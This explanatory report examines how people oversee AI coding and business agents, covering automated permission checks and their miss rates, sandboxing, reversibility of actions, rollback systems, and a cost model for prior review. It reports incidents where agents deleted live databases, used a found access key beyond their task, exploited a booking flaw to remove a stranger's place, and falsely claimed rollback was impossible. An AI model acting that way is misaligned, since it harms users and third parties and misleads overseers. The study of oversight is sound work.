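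The comparison also depends on which sessions the safety systems flagged. Suppose, as an invented example, that they flagged 1,000 of 100,000 manual sessions and 3,000 of 100,000 automated ones, because the automated ones ran longer and contained more minor oddities. The reported shares would then mean 63 seriously harmful manual sessions and 72 automated ones. Without the real flagging rates, we can't tell from the two percentages which mode does more harm per session. The AI grader is a smaller worry, since it judged both groups and would have to be biased towards one of them to produce the gap.

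Anthropic sells Claude Code and gains if customers let agents run for longer. The programmer and blogger Simon Willison, who has no such stake, accepts in *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) that an automated check is better than constantly asking people to approve actions, but points out that this one still missed 11% of the dangerous commands. He wants more independent confirmation that it resists malicious instructions hidden in what the agent reads.

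Anthropic's earlier results were more modest. *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports that the check missed about 9 of 52 real cases (17%) in which an agent had overreached, and wrongly blocked 0.4% of ordinary actions. With so few cases, the true miss rate could plausibly be anywhere from 9% to 30%. In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the check had detected the danger but wrongly classified the action as one the user had consented to. Some of the 52 cases were actions that an employee had refused, so attentive people do catch some overreaches.

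The same post concludes that the check is "not a drop-in replacement for careful human review on high-stakes infrastructure". In August, even after the better results, Anthropic still recommended that users review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves. The evidence is fairly strong that the check outperforms someone clicking through requests while doing other work, but Anthropic has not tested it against a rested expert who reads ten requests a day about her own system.

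### What fewer interruptions are worth

Anthropic says that business customers who use auto mode submit about 25% more pull requests (proposed code changes). The time saved on clicking is probably a small part of this. In Trębacz and colleagues' snapshot of 10,000 actions by Codex, 720 would have needed the user's approval, or about an hour and a half of clicking at 8 seconds each. Waiting for the user to respond takes longer, especially at night. Vorwerck describes an engineer at Nuro, a self-driving technology company, who started an agent at 10 p.m. and found three pull requests in the morning. If the agent had asked a question at 10:05, it would have done nothing until he woke up.

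The 25% figure may still be misleading. Teams that adopt a new mode early are probably keener on AI, and may be busier, than teams that don't. Counting pull requests also doesn't measure their size or the quality of the code. Salerno and colleagues cite a study that found that pull requests written with AI are merged faster and receive fewer comments and reviews than those written by people alone. If so, some of the extra output may come from less checking after the code is written. A company could test this by turning the mode on for randomly chosen teams and counting the repairs their code needs over the following months.

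### From approving to interrupting

Experienced users had begun to give up step-by-step approval before Anthropic changed the default. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), published in February, reports that people with fewer than 50 Claude Code sessions behind them let the agent run without any manual approval in about 20% of sessions. By 750 sessions, the share was over 40%. Experienced users also interrupted the agent more, in about 9% of turns, compared with 5% for people with around 10 sessions. (A turn is the stretch of work between one message from the user and the next.)

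Anthropic interprets this as a change in users' strategy for overseeing the agent. New users approve each action and seldom need to interrupt, while experienced users let the agent work and step in when something looks wrong. If that is right, it is also some evidence for the objection that people adapt.

The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* gives a more reserved reading of the same data, in which experienced users grant agents more freedom but don't intervene much more often. The rise in interruptions from 5% to 9% may not reflect more intervention, because a new user can stop an action by refusing a request for approval, which doesn't count as an interruption, while someone who has switched off the requests can only interrupt. Many interruptions also have little to do with safety. The most common reason, at 32%, was to supply missing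 technical context or a correction, and in another 17% the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much. Anthropic acknowledges that experienced users may also take on harder tasks that need more correction.

Users seem to supervise less closely as tasks get harder. Among customers who build their own products on Anthropic's models, people were involved in some way in 87% of actions on the simplest tasks and 67% on complex ones. Both figures are probably too high, because the model that classified the actions sometimes recorded human involvement where there was none. The agent partly makes up for the looser supervision by stopping to ask questions. On the most complex tasks, Claude Code asked for clarification more than twice as often as on the simplest, and more often than users interrupted it.

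Comparable figures from outside Anthropic are mostly self-reported. In Salerno and colleagues' survey, 69% of respondents said they interrupt or redirect agents, 52% check the result at the end, and 50% set limits in advance. About 40% let the agent run with little active monitoring. A third said they had become less careful about permission requests over time, and a fifth approved them by default. Both shares are probably higher in practice, because people tend to overstate their own diligence. Deadlines also affect review. One interviewee, who had three hours to deliver something, said they read none of the code.

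### What replaces approval of each action

*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) says that oversight of each action "is already showing strain" and lists alternatives such as reviewing plans and flagging irreversible actions. Current arrangements leave people a few larger decisions instead of many small ones.

| Arrangement | What the person still decides | What can get past her |
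|---|---|---|
| Limits set in advance | Which files, systems and kinds of action the agent may use | Unwanted actions within the limits |
| Approval of a plan | Whether the approach suits the goal | Steps that differ from the plan |
| Automated check that escalates | The few actions that the check refers to her | Harmful actions that the check allows |
| Review of finished work | Whether to accept the result | Effects that happened before the review |

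Limits on what an agent can do replace most requests for human approval. A sandbox is a closed-off area of a computer where an agent can act freely without affecting anything outside. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) cites Anthropic's finding that sandboxing cut approval requests in Claude Code by 84%. In the OpenAI snapshot, 9,280 of the 10,000 actions stayed inside the sandbox and needed nobody's approval. *Agent-Native Applications* (Luo and Leon-Garcia, 2026) proposes writing such limits into a whole application's specification as a "behavioral envelope", which other software enforces whatever the agent decides. The specification also sets checkpoints where the agent must pause for a person.

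Setting limits means deciding about actions that nobody has proposed yet, and most people avoid doing so. One group in Yan's experiment could set a standing rule of "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four kinds of action, such as spending money. They chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, so most decisions came back to them later. They then blocked only about 40% of the unrequested actions, a smaller share than people without rules blocked. Some firms have drawn firmer lines. Vorwerck quotes a manager at Garner Health, a healthcare technology company, who set the check not to approve emails and other messages to people.

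An agent can also respect every limit and still do something the user didn't want. One of Salerno and colleagues' interviewees gave an agent access to a whole workspace so that it could change one project, and the agent changed others too. *Explicit authorization scope improves LLM-based permission checking in coding agents* (2026) found that automated checks distinguish authorised from unauthorised actions better when the request states what the agent may do.

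Approving a plan suits people because they seem more willing to think about what an agent should do than how it should do it. In Anthropic's study of 400,000 sessions, users made about 70% of the decisions about what to do but only 20% of those about how to do it. A plan also puts each step in context, unlike a request to run a single command. But the agent may depart from the plan. Mitchell and colleagues cite a study of experienced developers who treated an agent's plan as a "faithful proxy" for what it would do. A long task may also need approval at intermediate points, since one early error can spoil everything that follows. Salerno and colleagues describe an experiment in which 48 participants preferred this to a single confirmation at the end.

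When an automated check reviews an agent's requests, the person sees only those the check can't settle. The check in Codex turned down 7 of the 720 requests it received. The agent found a safer way in four of these cases and stopped to ask the user in three. OpenAI's *Auto-review* describes the check as replacing the reviewer without giving the agent extra permissions. The check caught 90.3% of artificial test cases in which an agent overreached. Trębacz and colleagues warn that it doesn't guarantee security or protect against a model that hides its intentions, partly because it doesn't review what happens inside the sandbox.

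Sending people the right cases doesn't ensure that they decide them well. In another group in Yan's experiment, a model allowed 8 of the 18 actions and referred the other 10 to the participant, including all seven that went beyond the task. Participants still approved those seven 46% of the time. A referral would probably work better if it explained why the model had stopped the action and whether anyone could undo it.

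Users also need a way to rule out a whole approach as well as a single command. One of Salerno and colleagues' interviewees refused several requests while debugging a program. The agent stopped asking and continued by another route, and the interviewee couldn't tell whether that route respected the refusals. An agent that has to find a safer way after every refusal will often switch routes like this, usually harmlessly.

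Reviewing an agent's finished work suits software unusually well, because a programmer can run and test the code before anyone depends on it. Anthropic notes that in law, medicine or finance, checking an agent's output may take as much expertise as producing it. The review also comes too late to prevent anything the agent has already sent, paid or deleted outside the sandbox.

Regulators could still require human approval for every action. Anthropic argues that this would create friction without necessarily making anyone safer, and wants rules to focus on whether people can monitor and intervene effectively. The argument serves Anthropic's commercial interests, but its critics partly agree. Mitchell and colleagues also want to save human attention for the decisions that need it. They differ from Anthropic over who has to do the work, and want developers to build in friction and employers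 to provide time, training and breaks. These measures would make agents slower and more expensive to use. Developers could accept those drawbacks if autonomy is a design choice, as Feng and colleagues argue.

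## Which of an AI agent's actions can be undone?

Once an agent's action has taken effect outside the sandbox, how much a person can still correct depends on what the agent did, which tools it used, and who has reacted to the action since. Database engineers worked on this problem in the 1980s, and researchers are now adapting their methods to AI agents.

### Four kinds of action

*Revisable by Design* (Zhai, Li and Wang, 2026) sorts actions by what it takes to undo their effects outside the agent.

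| Class | Everyday example | Example for an agent | What undoing it takes |
|---|---|---|---|
| No change to the world | Looking up a train time | Reading a file | Nothing |
| Exactly reversible | Switching on a light | Creating a file | The opposite action, such as deleting the file |
| Compensable | Booking a train ticket | Sending an email that contains a mistake | A further action with a cost, such as paying a cancellation fee or sending a correction |
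| Irreversible | Burning the only print of a photograph | Deleting unique data that has no backup | No remedy exists, or it costs too much |

The table leaves out the agent's own notes and reasoning because software can always roll them back to an earlier point. Removing the agent's record of booking a flight does not cancel the booking with the airline.

The idea of compensation comes from databases, where long transactions can hold resources while shorter ones wait. In *SAGAS*, Garcia-Molina and Salem (1987) proposed splitting a long transaction into a sequence of short ones, called a saga, and letting other users' transactions run in between. The database system guarantees that it will either complete the whole sequence or run "compensating transactions" to amend the completed part.

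Suppose a travel company's system books a flight and a hotel, then finds that no hire car is available. Both bookings are already in the database, so the system cancels the hotel and then the flight. This frees the seat, but another customer may already have seen that the flight was full and bought a ticket from a different airline. Cancelling completed actions in this way, known as compensation, leaves the world in an acceptable state that may differ from the original one.

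### What a better model cannot do

According to Zhai and colleagues, a more capable model can't lower the cost of undoing what an agent has already done. They prove this separately for each class of action. If the user changes her mind after an action that changed nothing, there is nothing to undo. Undoing a reversible action costs as much as performing its opposite. Making up for a compensable action always costs something, and after an irreversible action the agent can't fully meet her new request. The result follows directly from how they define the classes, so it needs no experimental support.

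Better tools are worth paying for because they can make an agent's actions easier to undo. A booking service could offer free cancellation for a day, and an email program could hold each message for a minute before sending it. An organisation can also have the agent take irreversible steps last, which gives the user the most time to object.

The result is limited because the proof takes the price of compensation as given. A better model may find a cheaper remedy, such as asking a restaurant to move a deposit to another date instead of giving it up. It should also make fewer mistakes.

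Zhai and colleagues also work out how far back an agent should go when the user changes the task. They count two losses, what the agent gives up to compensate for earlier actions and the work it has to abandon. Suppose an agent planning a staff dinner reads about restaurants in steps 1 to 4, pays one of them a €50 deposit in step 5, and arranges the rest in steps 6 to 12. The user then says that a guest can't climb stairs, which rules out that restaurant. Their rule is to return to the point just before the earliest compensable or irreversible action that conflicts with the new request. Here that is the end of step 4, so the agent loses €50 and eight steps of work. Starting again would lose the same €50 and all twelve steps.

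They tested this rule on simulated tasks such as planning an event, in 1,008 runs with the model DeepSeek-V3. The results were about as good as those from starting again, and the agent wasted 14.6 times fewer steps. But the rule can undo too much, because the algorithm reverses everything after the point of return. For example, if the agent ordered flowers in step 9, the algorithm cancels them even if they suit the new restaurant just as well.

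Zhai and colleagues use the share of an agent's tools that are harmless or exactly reversible to predict how costly its changes will be. If half of the tools are in these two classes, the researchers expect at least half of the agent's actions to carry an unavoidable cost. That holds only if the agent uses all its tools about equally often. An agent with one tool for reading files and another for sending emails might read 190 files and send 10 emails, so only 5% of its actions would be hard to undo.

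### Three conditions for exact restoration

Waghmare and Sufi (2026), in *Can You Undo It?*, set out what must hold before anyone can count on restoring the earlier state exactly:

- The earlier state is on record in full, in a version history or in a copy made before the action.
- Whoever took the action already has the power to write that state back, without anyone else's help.
- Nobody outside has seen, received or acted on the change.

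Suppose an insurer's agent wrongly marks a claim as refused and emails the customer. The log shows the claim was open before, and the agent can set it back to "open", so the first two conditions hold. The third doesn't, because the customer has read the email and may already have borrowed money to replace her fridge. An apology and a quick payment would compensate her but not restore her earlier situation.

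The third condition also explains a disagreement between the two papers. Zhai and colleagues give a sent email as an example of a compensable action, while Waghmare and Sufi treat any message deliberately sent to outsiders as irreversible. Both can be right, because a correction is enough if the email gave the wrong time for a meeting, but not if it sent a customer's medical file to a stranger. A single label for "send email" has to cover both cases, and Waghmare and Sufi choose the more cautious label.

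They applied their definitions to 536 tools that agents can use through the Model Context Protocol, a common standard for connecting AI models to other software. The tools come from 20 providers' packages and do things like edit files, query databases and handle payments. The registry has five classes instead of four because it puts actions that are hard to recover from in their own class, such as those that need a person or an outside process to reverse them. Sufi then rated a sample of the tools himself.

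| Class | Tools in the registry | Share | Tools in the sample | Sufi's ratings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No effect | 333 | 62.1% | 34 | 29 |
| Restorable | 31 | 5.8% | 31 | 2 |
| Compensable | 18 | 3.4% | 18 | 26 |
| Hard to recover | 39 | 7.3% | 33 | 26 |
| Irreversible | 115 | 21.5% | 34 | 65 |

Most of the tools change nothing. Of the 203 that change something, the registry rates 115 (57%) as irreversible and only 31 (15%) as exactly restorable. These figures count the available tools, not how often agents use them.

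The labels are drafts. Sufi rated 148 of the 150 tools in the sample, leaving out two for lack of evidence, and agreed with only 75 of the labels. He considered 67 tools harder to undo than their labels indicated, and six easier. The sample included every tool labeled restorable in the registry, yet he put only two in that class. One reason is that many changes send out a notification, and a reviewer who counts every notification as disclosure will conclude that outsiders nearly always learn something.

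Sufi's ratings are not an independent check either. He is a co-author, and he made 139 of the 148 ratings by approving an AI's suggestions in batches. At least one suggestion was wrong because it missed that a tool could write to a file. So the agreement rate of about 50% doesn't measure how accurate the registry is. The totals differ least for tools that change nothing, so the 62.1% figure is probably more reliable than the split among the other tools.

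The registry may also count too many actions as irreversible, because it classes each tool by its broadest effect. For example, it classes a tool for changing database records as irreversible, but in their own tests Waghmare and Sufi saved the old value before using that tool and then restored it. An organisation can move some actions into a milder class by making such copies, if it confirms that the copy exists before the agent acts.

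The same action can be reversible on one computer and not on another. Waghmare and Sufi closed browser tabs that contained unsaved text and then reopened them. Text in a plain box came back in Chromium and Firefox but not in Safari. Text in an editor with formatting was lost in all three. If an agent closes a tab to tidy up, whether an employee loses unsaved writing may therefore depend on the browser and the kind of text box.

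### When restoring a file destroys a colleague's work

A saved copy may not be enough to undo an agent's action if other people have kept working. Suppose a claims manual has one rule that lets staff pay up to 500 dollars without a receipt and another that gives customers 30 days to file a claim.

1. At 9:00, the software saves a copy of the manual.
2. At 9:01, an AI agent wrongly changes the limit in the first rule to 5,000 dollars.
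3. At 9:30, a colleague correctly changes the second rule to 60 days.
4. At 10:00, a manager notices the 5,000 dollars and wants to undo the agent's edit.

The simplest method is to restore the snapshot, the whole copy from 9:00. This returns the limit to 500 dollars, but it also returns the deadline to 30 days and erases the colleague's work. She may not find out until a customer complains.

A conditional restore first checks whether the file is still exactly as the agent left it. Here a colleague has since edited the file, so the software changes nothing and leaves the decision to a person. This preserves the colleague's edit, but the wrong limit stays in force until someone corrects it.

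A merge compares the saved copy, the agent's version and the current file. Comparing the first two shows that the agent changed 500 to 5,000, and the software reverses only that change in the current file. The manual then has the right limit and the new deadline. If the colleague had edited the same line as the agent, the software could not determine which words to keep and would leave the file for a person to fix.

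Waghmare and Sufi ran all three methods on small text files and got these results:

| What happened after the agent's edit | Snapshot | Conditional restore | Merge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody edited the file | Removes the mistake | Removes the mistake | Removes the mistake |
| A colleague edited another paragraph | Removes the mistake, erases her work | Leaves the mistake, keeps her work | Removes the mistake, keeps her work |
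| A colleague edited the same line | Removes the mistake, erases her work | Leaves the mistake, keeps her work | Leaves the mistake, keeps her work |

The results were the same for all four test files, but the files differed only in their characters and line endings, so the test is closer to a demonstration than to a measurement of how often each method works. The edits were also made one after another, with nobody typing while the software restored the file. In an office, someone could easily be typing at that moment.

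Merging has another weakness, which follows from the third condition. Suppose the colleague read the agent's version and, only because of the agent's mistake, added to the second rule that claims over 5,000 dollars need a manager's signature. A merge would keep her sentence because it is in a different paragraph. Software that compares text can't detect that her sentence depends on the mistake, so someone who knows the manual has to read the result.

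In other kinds of software, too, trying to undo an agent's action can erase someone else's later work. Git, a tool programmers use to save their changes, has a standard command for undoing the latest saved change. In one of Waghmare and Sufi's tests, an agent saved a change and then a colleague saved another. The command removed the colleague's change from the project's history and left the agent's in place. In a database test, an agent created a table and somebody else added a row to it. Deleting the table returned the database to exactly its original state, but the new row was lost. Comparing only the database's state before and after would have shown a perfect recovery. Waghmare and Sufi therefore recommend checking after any restoration that the mistake is gone and that everyone's later work is still there.

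### How current systems recover

The most direct way to undo an agent's actions is to restore a checkpoint. *AgentRewind* (Zhuang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that saves the agent's files and its record of the conversation before each decision the model makes. When the agent gets stuck, it picks an earlier checkpoint and writes a short note about what went wrong. The system then restores the files and the record to that point and adds the note to help the agent avoid repeating the mistake.

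The model GPT-5.4 completed 62.2% of 82 long engineering tasks, each with 5 to 12 requirements, when it could only carry on from where it was, and 87.8% when it could rewind. The agent also got another chance at 50 runs that had already failed, starting from the same point. It completed the task in 30% of them with rewinding and in 8% without.

One task shows why carrying on after a mistake is often not enough. An agent had to repair a software library and catalogue a set of test files, six of which were deliberately damaged. It ran the catalogue program with the wrong setting, which overwrote the six damaged files with valid ones. Without rewinding, the agent later made new damaged files that behaved correctly but were not identical to the originals, so it failed. An agent that restarted from scratch recovered the originals each time but lost its finished repairs to the library, and failed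 after 26 restarts. The agent with AgentRewind went back to just before it ran the catalogue program, kept the repairs and completed the task.

The system has to restore the files and the agent's record together. When Zhuang and colleagues rewound only the record, success fell to 43.9%, well below the rate without any rewinding, presumably because the record no longer matched the files. Without the notes on failed attempts, success was 51.2%.

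These gains probably overstate what an office would see. Zhuang and colleagues designed the tasks so that an early step can spoil a later one, which suits rewinding. On Terminal-Bench 2.0, a set of tasks by other researchers, success rose only from 78.7% to 83.1%. In the 82 tasks, a program also reported which requirement the agent had failed after each submission. An agent that sends a wrong refusal letter gets no such report, so it may never detect that it should rewind.

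*ROLLBACK THE WORLD, KEEP THE REFLECTION* (Yu, Yao and colleagues, 2026) addresses part of this problem with a system in which a second model reviews the agent's work at intervals, even if the agent hasn't asked for help, and more often when the work looks doubtful. If the reviewer decides to go back, a separate step picks the latest checkpoint that doesn't contain the cause of the failure. The system keeps general lessons from the abandoned attempt but drops statements about the current situation, since the rollback may have made them false. On three sets of tests, the system raised average success by up to 6.57 percentage points over earlier methods.

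With an undo stack, the system keeps a list of the agent's actions instead of saving the whole state. It reverses them one by one, starting with the latest, because later actions often depend on earlier ones. If an agent creates a customer account and then moves an order into it, the system has to move the order out before deleting the account.

STRATUS, a system of AI agents that repairs faults in cloud computing services, combines an undo stack with checkpoints. Kang, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *POLAR*, describe how it groups repairs into limited transactions and scores the fault's severity. If a transaction makes the situation worse, a separate "undo agent" reverses its actions. Suppose a fault's score rises from 40 to 55 after the agents restart a server and then change a setting. The undo agent would restore the old setting first and then deal with the restart, and the agents could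 try something else. This prevents a failed repair from adding to the damage only if the severity score registers that damage. If a repair brought the service back by deleting customers' saved searches, a score based on error messages would improve, so the undo agent would not reverse the deletion.

The evidence for methods like this comes mainly from test environments. *Advancements in Cloud-Native Systems* (2026), a review of research on cloud software, found only one study of agent applications in production use.

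Compensating actions are the third method. SagaLLM applies the 1987 idea to agents by preparing a compensating action for each step when it plans the work, then running these actions in reverse order if something fails. Kang and colleagues tested a simplified version on simulated customer service for an airline, a shop and a phone company. Across six models and the three types of customer service, it raised the average score in 7 of the 18 combinations and lowered it in 11. Two of the stronger models did worse with it in all three types. The score measures how well the agent completed its tasks, so the method may have prevented some harm that the score doesn't directly capture. But an organisation shouldn't assume that it can add compensation without making the agent worse at its tasks.

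Kang and colleagues' system, POLAR, looks for a way to undo an action before the agent takes it. It scores each step of the undo path from 0 to 1, with deductions for things like cancellation fees, and gives the whole path its lowest step's score. Nine reversible changes and one irreversible one therefore score zero. This is sensible, because undoing the nine changes doesn't help a customer whose data the tenth made public.

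### Effects outside the agent's workspace

AgentRewind restores only the files in the agent's working folder. It does not undo network requests or calls to outside services, and rewinding can lead the agent to repeat them. If an agent pays a supplier at step 30 and then returns to step 20, its restored record no longer includes the payment, so it may pay again unless its note mentions the payment. Waghmare and Sufi cite a system called ACRFence that keeps a separate record of irreversible effects to prevent such repeats.

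Few researchers have worked on undoing an agent's effects outside its own system. In *Always-On Agents*, Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues (2026) surveyed 435 works on agents that keep information between sessions. Of these, 269 deal with retrieving stored information, 127 with updating it, 66 with deleting it, and only 27 (6%) with any form of rollback. Most of those 27 presumably concern easier kinds of rollback, such as correcting a fact in the agent's memory or reversing a half-finished task. Undoing a payment or a deletion outside the system is "rarer still", though Ding and colleagues give no separate count. They don't claim to cover the whole literature, and their figures describe research, not commercial products. Banks and airlines have handled refunds and cancellations for decades, and agents can use those services too.

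Ding and colleagues trace part of the gap to poor records. Suppose an agent stores a wrong address for a supplier on Monday and sends twelve orders to it during the week. If the record of each order shows which stored address the agent used, staff can find all twelve in a minute. If not, they have to check every order the agent sent. If the system doesn't record this link when the agent acts, it can't reliably reconstruct it later.

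Common tests of agents also give developers little reason to work on recovery, because they check whether an action was right but not whether anyone could trace and undo a wrong one. *UndoBench* (2026) tests recovery using 36 business workflows and 36 faults that interrupt them at different points, before or after an outside system has changed. It measures how well an agent recovers separately from how well it does the task when nothing goes wrong.

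### Replit: the rollback that the agent ruled out

In July 2025, the software entrepreneur Jason Lemkin was building an application with an AI agent from Replit, a company whose tools let people create software by describing it. During a code freeze, when nothing was supposed to change, the agent deleted the live database. According to Fortune (2025), the agent told Lemkin that a rollback would not work.

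Lemkin did get the data back. In posts that LatestLY reproduces, he wrote that Replit had called a rollback impossible but that "the rollback did work". Fortune instead describes him as recovering the data manually. Lemkin suspected that the agent had either made up its answer or not known about the recovery options.

All three conditions for restoring the data seem to have held. An earlier version existed, Lemkin was able to restore it, and there is no sign that outsiders had acted on the deletion. But he lacked correct information about his options, and Sterz and colleagues count such information among the requirements for effective oversight. A less stubborn user might have believed the agent and given up on recoverable data. Information about whether a rollback is possible should therefore come from the system that stores the copies, not from the agent that caused the damage.

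Replit's rollback can also erase good work done since the copy was made, just as restoring the snapshot of the claims manual can. According to documentation quoted by The Stack, it reverses the user's edits as well as the agent's, along with database changes, and affects the "entire development environment". Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, called the deletion unacceptable. The company then began to separate test databases from live ones automatically and to improve its rollback system.

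### PocketOS: backups that disappeared with the data

On 24 April 2026, a coding agent deleted the live database and backups of PocketOS, which provides software to car rental businesses. Aquino (2026) interviewed the founder, Jeremy Crane, about the incident for *How to manage AI agents without wrecking your business*. The agent, made by Cursor and running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, was working in a test environment when it ran into a problem with login details. It decided to delete a storage volume at Railway, the company that hosts PocketOS's data, and used an access key it found in an unrelated file. The key allowed any operation, including deletion, and Railway's system didn't require confirmation. PocketOS's customers lost access to reservations and new sign-ups.

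Crane was watching on his computer, but the incident took nine seconds. A human on the loop can't stop an action that is over before he understands it, so the outcome depended on recovery.

Railway kept the backups on the same volume as the data, so a single command deleted both. The AI Incident Database, a public collection of reports on AI failures, records that PocketOS restored a three-month-old copy. Staff began rebuilding the missing bookings by hand from payment records, calendars and confirmation emails, and expected this to take weeks. This was compensation rather than full reversal, because a payment record shows that a customer paid but may not show which car she wanted or when she planned to return it.

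Railway then recovered the deleted data, "apparently in full", according to Tom's Hardware. The earlier state had therefore survived, but Crane couldn't restore it himself, so the second condition had failed. For some time he had reason to think the first had failed too, because Railway's initial messages suggested that it couldn't recover the data. The third also failed, because Crane was still working to restore service thirty hours after the deletion, and no backup could make up for the time the rental businesses had lost. Any bookings they had taken since the deletion would also have to be merged with the recovered ones.

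Railway has since extended a policy of delaying deletions by 48 hours, the kind of change to tools that Zhai and colleagues recommend. Customers can reverse a deletion during that time, even if the agent is no more careful than before. However, someone who wants sensitive data deleted immediately, perhaps because one of their own customers has asked for it, has to wait or needs a separate way to delete it.

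### The gym booking: permission to remove but not to restore

In August 2026, Australian media reported that a man named Andrew had asked his AI assistant to get him into a fully booked fitness class. Axios' *Tenacious AI agents expose dark side of machine autonomy* (2026) describes how the assistant found a security flaw in the gym's booking system and used it to reserve classes months beyond the normal limit. When Andrew asked it to move him up a waiting list, the assistant discovered that any user could cancel another user's place, and it removed a stranger from the list.

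Andrew asked the assistant to reverse the removal. According to Information Age, the assistant replied, "Bad news – I can't add them back", and explained that it lacked the necessary authorisation. A notice from the Australian Signals Directorate, the government's cybersecurity agency, states that Andrew had not explicitly approved the removal and that the agent could not reverse it (ASD, 2026).

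The loss was small, one person's place on a waiting list, but the assistant didn't recover it. The second condition failed because the booking system let anyone cancel a place but checked who was adding one, so the assistant couldn't undo the cancellation. Companies often test whether an agent has permission to act, but they should also test whether it has permission to undo the action. If it doesn't, they should treat the action as one that only somebody else can undo.

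The gym's staff could presumably have put the stranger back on the list if somebody had told them in time. But the stranger might already have seen the cancellation and made other plans, and once the class was over, the gym could only have offered a place in another one.

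## When can reversal afterwards replace review beforehand?

Before an organisation drops prior review, it has to know how much harm an error does, how hard it is to repair, and how likely anyone is to find it in time. The stranger who lost a place in a gym class suffered little, although nobody gave the place back. A benefits office that wrongly stops a family's payments does far more harm, even if it can restart them with one click, because the family may not object for months.

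### What later correction is worth

The invented insurer's AI wrongly decides 2,000 of its 100,000 claims a year, and each error has so far done €3,000 of harm. Suppose the insurer now finds a share d of the errors afterwards and puts each one right for €500, which covers staff time and some compensation for the wait. The average loss per error is then

500d + 3,000(1 − d).

Reviewers who read every claim still cost €0.8 million and catch half of the errors beforehand. Leaving wrongful changes aside, the results are:

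| Share of errors found later | Loss per error | Total loss without review | Saved by review | Net result of review |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | €2,750 | €5.5m | €2.75m | gain of €1.95m |
| 50% | €1,750 | €3.5m | €1.75m | gain of €0.95m |
| 90% | €750 | €1.5m | €0.75m | loss of €0.05m |

Review beforehand stops paying for itself once the insurer finds 88% of the errors later. Appeals alone are unlikely to reveal that many, since patients and doctors appealed only 11.5% of Medicare Advantage refusals. The insurer would have to look for errors itself, for instance by searching for every claim from a storm once one complaint shows that the weather program was wrong about it. Having staff reread every claim a week after the decision would cost as much as having them read it beforehand, plus €500 for each error they found.

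How quickly errors are found matters as much as the share found. If errors take a year to surface and each then costs €2,000 to correct, the average loss per error is still €2,100 even when 90% are found. Prior review would then save €2.1 million, well above its cost.

Customers also report some errors more readily than others. A customer may complain if the insurer wrongly refuses her claim, but she probably won't if it pays her too much. The insurer therefore needs a separate estimate of d for each kind of error.

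Even at 90%, good reversal can replace only the review of every claim, and reviewing the riskiest claims is still worthwhile. If the riskiest tenth of claims contains 60% of the errors, as in the earlier example, reviewing that tenth costs €80,000 and catches 600 errors, which saves €450,000 at €750 each. Reversal therefore has to be much better to replace selective review than to replace the review of every claim.

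### Why it can pay to keep a choice open

Arrow and Fisher (1974), in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*, and Claude Henry, in the same year, studied decisions such as whether to develop wild land. Development can't be undone, but people who wait can still develop the land later, when they may know more about what it is worth wild. This makes waiting more valuable, even for someone who doesn't mind risk. The OECD calls the extra value "quasi-option value", the value of the information gained by delaying an irreversible commitment.

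Suppose an AI agent proposes to delete the insurer's old claim photographs, which cost €10,000 a year to store. The insurer plans two years ahead. There is a 20% chance that, after the first year, a court will rule that customers may reopen those claims, which would cost the insurer €80,000 if it had deleted the photographs.

- Deleting now saves €20,000 in storage and carries an expected loss of €16,000, so it is worth €4,000.
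- Keeping the photographs for both years, whatever the court decides, saves nothing.
- Keeping them for one year and then deciding is worth €8,000, because there is an 80% chance that the insurer can safely delete them and save the second year's €10,000.

A manager who compares only the first two options will delete the photographs, although waiting is worth twice as much. Waiting has value only because the insurer will learn the ruling. If no ruling were due, the insurer should delete the photographs at once. Similarly, a pause before an agent's irreversible action helps only if someone uses it to find something out, such as whether the backup opens. If the user clicks "approve" an hour later without looking, the pause has only delayed the action.

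Hanemann (1985), in *Quasi-Option Value*, points out that Arrow and Fisher assumed information would arrive whether or not anyone developed the land. Often people can get the information only by acting. An insurer that never lets its AI settle a claim won't learn how many customers would dispute the AI's decisions, so it would do better to start with a small trial on claims it can easily reopen.

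"Keep it reversible" is poor advice when both choices can do lasting harm, and caution can also cause losses that nobody can undo. The OECD notes that the costs of a policy may be irreversible too, for example when a firm buys equipment that has only one use. A builder who waits six weeks for the money to repair her van may lose her business. In the photograph example, suppose there is a 1% chance that thieves steal the files during the year of waiting, which would cost €500,000. Waiting is then worth only €3,000, and the insurer should delete the photographs now.

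### A rule for four actions

The cost rule for review can take account of all this. Let R be the cost of putting right an error that someone finds in time, and H the harm of an error that nobody corrects. With p as the AI's error rate, q as the catch rate and c as the cost of one review, prior review pays when

pq[dR + (1 − d)H] > c.

If no later action can repair the damage, R is as large as H, and finding the error afterwards does not help. Any harm from the delay is included in c. If the delay is likely to bring useful information, the value of that information belongs on the left side.

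All the numbers in the table are invented. The AI errs in 2% of cases and the reviewer catches half of those errors, so a review is worth 1% of the expected loss per error. Each review costs €8.

| Action | Harm if never corrected | Cost to put right | Chance of finding it in time | Expected loss per error | Value of one review |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Draft of an internal memo | €300 | €5 | 95% | €20 | €0.20 |
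| Refund of about €100 | €100 | €20 | 50% | €60 | €0.60 |
| Denial of a welfare benefit | €6,000 | €1,500 | 12% | €5,460 | €54.60 |
| Deletion of records without a backup | €50,000 | €50,000 | makes no difference | €50,000 | €500 |

The AI can write the memo and pay the refund without prior review, but a person should check the denial and the deletion first. The refund doesn't need review because so little is at stake, even though half of the errors are never discovered. A much better appeals process would not replace review of the denial. Even if the agency found 90% of its wrongful denials, a review beforehand would still be worth €19.50.

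For the deletion, keeping a temporary copy can be a better safeguard than review. Reviewers who miss half of the errors leave an expected loss of €500 per deletion. Suppose the software instead keeps a copy for 48 hours, as Railway now does, and staff notice 99% of wrong deletions in that time and restore the records for €100. The expected loss falls to about €12 without any review. If staff notice only half, the loss is about €500 again, so the copy has little advantage over review unless somebody is likely to notice within two days that the records are gone.

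### How other rules compare

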